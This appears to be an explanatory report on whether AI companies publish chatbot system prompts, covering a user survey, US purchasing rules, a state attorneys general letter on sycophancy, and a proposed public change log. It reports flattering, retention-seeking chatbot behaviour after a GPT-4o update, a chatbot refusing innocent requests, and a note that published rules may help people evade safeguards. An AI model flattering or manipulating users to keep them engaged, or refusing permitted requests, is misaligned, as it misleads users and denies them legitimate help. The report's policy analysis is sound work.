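Claude appears to be the only large consumer chatbot whose maker still publishes its current system prompts. If Willison was right in April 2026 that no other major AI lab did so, the makers of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI kept theirs private. He did not list the companies he had checked, and any of them could have changed its policy since. He may not have counted Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, as a major lab, so its practice is less certain. xAI's prompts for Grok are still on GitHub, but the versions there date from November 2025.

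The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), part of the nonprofit's comparison of AI companies, lists the prompts in xAI's repository. These include text that xAI adds when outside developers use Grok through the API. Anthropic's archive does not cover API use of Claude. The comparison lists "no transparency" for the frontier models of three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Such comparisons go out of date quickly. This one dates from November 2025, and xAI's repository has since gone out of date.

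Microsoft publishes sample prompts for developers building their own products on Azure, its cloud service. These templates don't show what Copilot receives. When Neumann and colleagues gathered official prompts in July 2025, they found 17 Microsoft templates, averaging about 600 characters, while Anthropic's nine prompts averaged almost 12,000. Neumann and colleagues also quote Microsoft training material that suggests developers tell their chatbots to "respectfully decline" when someone asks for the system prompt.

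### The case against publishing

The usual reasons for confidentiality, as Neumann and colleagues list them, are to prevent attacks, keep safety measures working and protect a company's methods.

Publishing a rule can help people evade it. For example, xAI's rule that Grok should assume good intent in image requests could show a person with bad intentions that ambiguous wording might get through. Of the 109 people Neumann and colleagues surveyed, 73% accepted security risk as a valid argument against publishing prompts, and 57% accepted misuse risk as one. But these are opinions, and no public study seems to have measured whether a chatbot becomes easier to abuse once people can read its prompt.

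Anthropic has published its prompts since 2024 and has kept adding safety rules to them, which it would be unlikely to do if publication regularly defeated the rules. It does withhold the parts that would most help people evade its safeguards, such as the wording of its reminders and what triggers its classifiers. Unpublished prompts also often leak, so secrecy mainly keeps them from people who don't go looking. The concern about evasion also applies only to some lines. Knowing that Claude should let people end a conversation doesn't help anyone get around a rule, so a company could withhold a few sensitive passages and publish the rest.

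Companies may also fear that rivals will copy their prompts, though the evidence for this argument is thin. Anthropic has presumably put a good deal of effort into wording that makes Claude write plainly, and a rival could copy it for free. But Anthropic leaves commercial secrets out of its system cards and still publishes its core prompts, so it can't think rivals gain much from them. Many of the lines also correct the habits of one particular model and might do little for another.

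Willison thinks tool descriptions are arguably more important than the published prompts for people who want to get the most out of Claude, and they may well be more valuable to competitors too. Survey respondents had little sympathy for commercial worries. They ranked legal liability and brand protection lowest among the arguments against publishing, and one wrote that transparency might be a problem for the AI company, "but that is no concern of mine".

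There is much better evidence that people misread single lines. After Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, readers blamed the lines they could see, but xAI said the cause was in lines that were hidden from them. Anthropic's deletion of the line about Trump's presidency could look political to anyone who didn't know the reason. Neumann and colleagues give another example, in which Anthropic first permitted creative writing on sexual or violent themes, within limits, and within months ruled out graphic versions. Someone reading the two prompts could attribute the change to a lawsuit, a scandal or a change of mind.

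Even a careful reader may be misled, because a chatbot does not always do what its prompt says. Neumann and colleagues cite research in which models failed to follow their system prompts consistently, particularly in long conversations. They add that companies and users can understand words such as "fair" and "neutral" differently, and that the model may not act on either meaning. An alarming or reassuring line may therefore have little effect on the chatbot's behaviour.

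But most of these misreadings happened because there was no explanation. One sentence about the new model's knowledge would have cleared up the Trump line. Keeping prompts secret doesn't stop people from guessing either. When Claude kept telling users to go to bed, they speculated about Anthropic's motives even though they had no prompt line to misread.

One worry is that publication pushes companies to hide their sensitive choices in training. If a line in a prompt brings bad headlines, a company could train the same behaviour into the model or, more quickly, move the line to an unpublished block of instructions. Published prompts would then probably shrink to harmless remarks. Anthropic's have instead grown much longer, with additions on sensitive subjects such as voting and self-harm. This is some evidence against the worry, but a long prompt can still leave out the most important line.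 Anthropic also announced in advance that it planned to carry one rule, on drug doses, into training.

xAI found a simpler way to avoid criticism of its prompts, if avoiding criticism was the aim: it stopped updating them. No public evidence shows why. If companies did start moving choices into training because of publication, outsiders would need disclosure about training as well, because secret prompts would only leave them with less information about both.

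### What users wanted to know

*Who Controls the Conversation?*, which appeared at a human-computer interaction conference in April 2026, reports a study of system prompts followed by a survey. Neumann and colleagues collected 1,309 prompts from nine sources. Only 32 came from official channels, and another 1,107 were mostly short prompts for single-purpose bots, such as a German teacher for beginners. The researchers coded 41 of the more reliable prompts by hand and used a language model to help sort the full set. They arrived at seven topics, including the AI's role, its communication style and its safety rules.

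They then surveyed people about prompts on these topics. The survey was completed by 110 people, and the researchers excluded one who had answered entirely in French. Participants read real examples, some from Anthropic and xAI, and rated how comfortable they were with each kind. They were most comfortable with safety rules and least comfortable with prompts that give the AI a role or persona. Only 12% had been unaware that system prompts exist.

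About 68% of respondents definitely wanted some transparency, another 21% said it depended on the situation, and 11% wanted none. The reasons they chose most often for wanting it, from a list of ten, were being able to trust the system, understanding what it can do and knowing its limits. More than half saw no personal reason to keep prompts hidden. Those who did mostly worried about having too much to read or thought publication impractical.

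People who answered "it depends" often mentioned high-stakes uses, such as handling private data or giving legal, medical or financial advice. Others became curious when something went wrong. One participant described innocent requests that the AI ignored or firmly refused, and wanted to see the instruction that caused this. Some didn't think they needed to see the instructions for routine questions.

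Participants were also asked when a chatbot should show this information. The most popular answers were at first use (60%), when the system is updated (55%) and whenever the user opens the settings (55%). These percentages seem to be based on the 97 people who had not rejected transparency outright, which would mean about 53 of the 109 participants wanted to hear about updates. The complete prompt was the most popular form of disclosure (27%), followed by a summary (23%). People tended to prefer the full text in the settings, a summary at the start of a new chat and pop-up notices for updates.

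With so few participants, a figure such as 55% could be off by about ten points even in a perfectly random sample. This sample was also English-speaking and used AI a lot, with about 44% using it at least daily. Neumann and colleagues measured what people say they want, and someone who asks for a 3,000-word prompt in a survey may never open it.

The survey is less informative about retention, because none of the ten reasons participants could choose for wanting transparency mentioned keeping people on the product. A few participants raised commercial motives unprompted, including one who thought companies might manipulate the AI into giving answers that benefit them. The questions covered only system prompts, so we don't know whether the participants who wanted to hear about updates would also want notice of a change in training.

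### What officials have asked for

In December 2025, American officials made two sets of demands within three days of each other, one about political neutrality and one about flattery. Only the demands about neutrality mention system prompts.

Russell Vought directs the White House budget office, which sets rules for federal purchasing. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025) told agencies how to ensure that the language models they buy are truthful and politically neutral, as President Trump had ordered in July. Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way for users to report biased answers, and a model, system or data card.

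System prompts belong to a second, optional tier. An agency may ask for them if its planned use of the model calls for closer checking. Vought singles out the instructions on what to do when reliable information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation. If the vendor is a reseller, the agency can ask about any system prompt the reseller has added. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, describes the arrangement the same way. Neumann and colleagues write that some jurisdictions require vendors to disclose system prompts, but Vought's memo does not.

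The vendor gives this material to the agency, and the memo requires neither to publish it. Vought also wants extra requests to focus on truthfulness and neutrality, so an official would have little reason to ask whether a prompt encourages people to keep talking. In a footnote, he suggests that agencies consider requiring updated disclosures when a vendor adds new features to a model under contract, which is the memo's closest equivalent to a change log. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

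Hickok (2026) objects that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to weak scrutiny. Departments have since had to write the memo's guidance into their own rules. In a May 2026 letter to purchasing staff, the US Department of Energy set mandatory documentation standards and contractual safeguards for the AI systems it buys (DOE, 2026).

The other demand came in a joint letter dated 9 December 2025, in which the state Attorneys General (2025) told thirteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Character.AI's parent, that flattering and delusional answers were endangering people. There were 42 of them, according to Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). They list "manipulating users to increase retention" among the dark patterns (designs that undermine people's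 ability to choose freely) that could make a company liable.

They did not ask for prompts. Several of their sixteen requests would reveal more about a case like the April 2025 update than a prompt could:

- Companies should keep a public log of incidents and of what they did to correct them.
- When they detect flattering or delusional answers, they should publish the "specific, documented changes to training data, fine-tuning, and evaluation frameworks".
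- They should count complaints about sycophancy and publish summary statistics.
- They should tell users directly if they were exposed to potentially harmful answers.
- They should keep decisions about model safety separate from "revenue optimization", and judge staff on safety as well as on user growth.

The request about training goes further than anything the three companies now do routinely. But it applies only after a company detects a problem, so a change that brought people back and drew no complaints would not appear in the log. The attorneys general asked the companies to commit by 16 January 2026. Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* notes that such joint letters have no legal force.

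A third text, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), summarises a code whose signatories agree to let independent experts assess their models for large-scale risks. The code is almost certainly the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The experts receive the system prompt, among other information, under strict confidentiality rules. A company can skip the assessment if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company cannot find suitable experts after a reasonable effort.

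| Text | Force | What companies would disclose | Who would see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal purchasing memo, December 2025 | Binds agencies, but asking for prompts is optional | System prompts, bias tests, content filters | The agency that buys the model |
| Letter from attorneys general, December 2025 | None | Incidents, training changes after a problem, complaint statistics | The public |
| European code of practice | Applies to signatories | System prompt, training data, past test results | Outside evaluators, in confidence |

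None of these texts requires a company to publish its consumer chatbot's system prompt or to warn users when the chatbot's behaviour changes. It is uncertain whether any law passed in 2026 does.

### A fuller change log

Neumann and colleagues propose that companies treat system prompts as versioned documents and record what changed, when, why and by whom, the expected effects, and a plan for reversing the change. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scored 13 AI companies, also treats a public change log as something developers should have. A log limited to prompts would not have included the cause of the April 2025 update, so logs need to cover training changes and test results too. The attorneys general have already asked for some of this information.

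A fuller log could have the following entries:

- **Text.** Every edit to any instruction the model receives, including tool descriptions and reminders.
- **Destination.** For each deleted rule, whether the company dropped it, trained it into the model or moved it elsewhere.
- **Reward signals.** Any signal added or removed in post-training, and which existing ones gained or lost weight.
- **Test results.** Every measure the company compared in an A/B test, for the released version and for the versions it rejected.
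- **Decision rule.** How the company planned to choose between versions, written down before the test.
- **Objections.** What expert testers disliked.

A company could publish a hash of any text it has good reason to withhold. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a document. Changing a single word of the document changes the code completely, but nobody can work back from the code to a long text. Outsiders would see that Anthropic had edited its long-conversation reminder on a certain day, even if they couldn't read it. An auditor with access to the real text could check that it matches the code. The company would have to hash the template rather than the finished prompt, because the finished prompt can contain each user's name and the date.

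Here is how these entries would have worked for the update that made ChatGPT flattering and for the paragraph Anthropic deleted from the Fable 5.1 prompt.

| Entry | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Would it show a retention motive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | The emergency edit of 27 April | The 81 missing words, which the archive already shows | No |
| Destination | Not relevant | Trained in, moved or dropped | No, but it could rule out other explanations |
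| Reward signals | The new thumbs-up signal | Any new signal against clinging to users | Only if a signal used return rates |
| Test results | More test users returned daily to the winning version | Return rates with and without the paragraph, if Anthropic compared them | It would show a gain in retention, but not that the gain mattered |
| Decision rule | How much the return rate counted | The same | Yes, if the company followed the rule |
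| Objections | The version was too eager to keep conversations going | Any similar remark | It would show that the company knew of the effect |

From the GPT-4o test results alone, the public could have learned in April what it learned in November. The company's motive would still have been unclear, because the winning version led on both preference and return rate.

Publishing results for rejected versions can help readers see which measure a company favoured when measures disagree. In an invented example, users prefer version A to the current model 52% of the time and version B 55% of the time, but 40.6% of A's users come back the next day compared with 40.1% of B's. If the two are equally accurate and safe and the company releases A, readers have good reason to think that the return rate decided it. A log of released versions alone would include only A's figures, so readers wouldn't know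 that B did better on user preference.

Publishing the rule a company uses to choose which version to release would show its priorities more directly. A company that follows the rule "Of the versions that pass our safety tests, release the one with the highest return rate" could release the same version as one that follows "release the version users prefer, provided accuracy does not fall", but the first is trying to bring users back and the second is trying to satisfy them without losing accuracy.

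The entry on where the rule went would be the most useful for explaining the Fable 5.1 deletion. If Anthropic had written that the new model no longer urged people to keep talking, anyone with API access could have tested the claim. If it had named an unpublished block, outsiders would know that the rule still applied. If it had written "dropped", the likely explanations would be that Anthropic wanted to fix abrupt endings or increase retention, and the test results could help show which. A record that Anthropic had run no user test of the change would make the retention explanation much weaker.

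Companies would object to publishing exact return rates, which competitors and investors would like to see. They could publish only the direction (higher, lower or no clear difference) and give the figures to an auditor in confidence, much as signatories to the European code give evaluators the system prompt. Companies also test far too many things to describe every one. Logging each prompt edit automatically would take almost no work, and the entries on tests and rewards could be limited to changes that reach all users of a model.

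A harder problem is that the company writes the log. It could leave out a test, or describe a retention rule as a rule about "satisfaction". The attorneys general asked for independent audits that regulators can review, and for protection for employees who raise concerns about sycophancy. Both would help. They also reminded the companies that state law forbids deceptive practices, so a false entry in a public log could expose a company to legal penalties. This might lead its lawyers to prefer vague wording, which is a reason to include some questions with only a few possible answers. For example, it is harder to answer "Did the return rate rise in the test?" with a phrase like "smoother and more natural".
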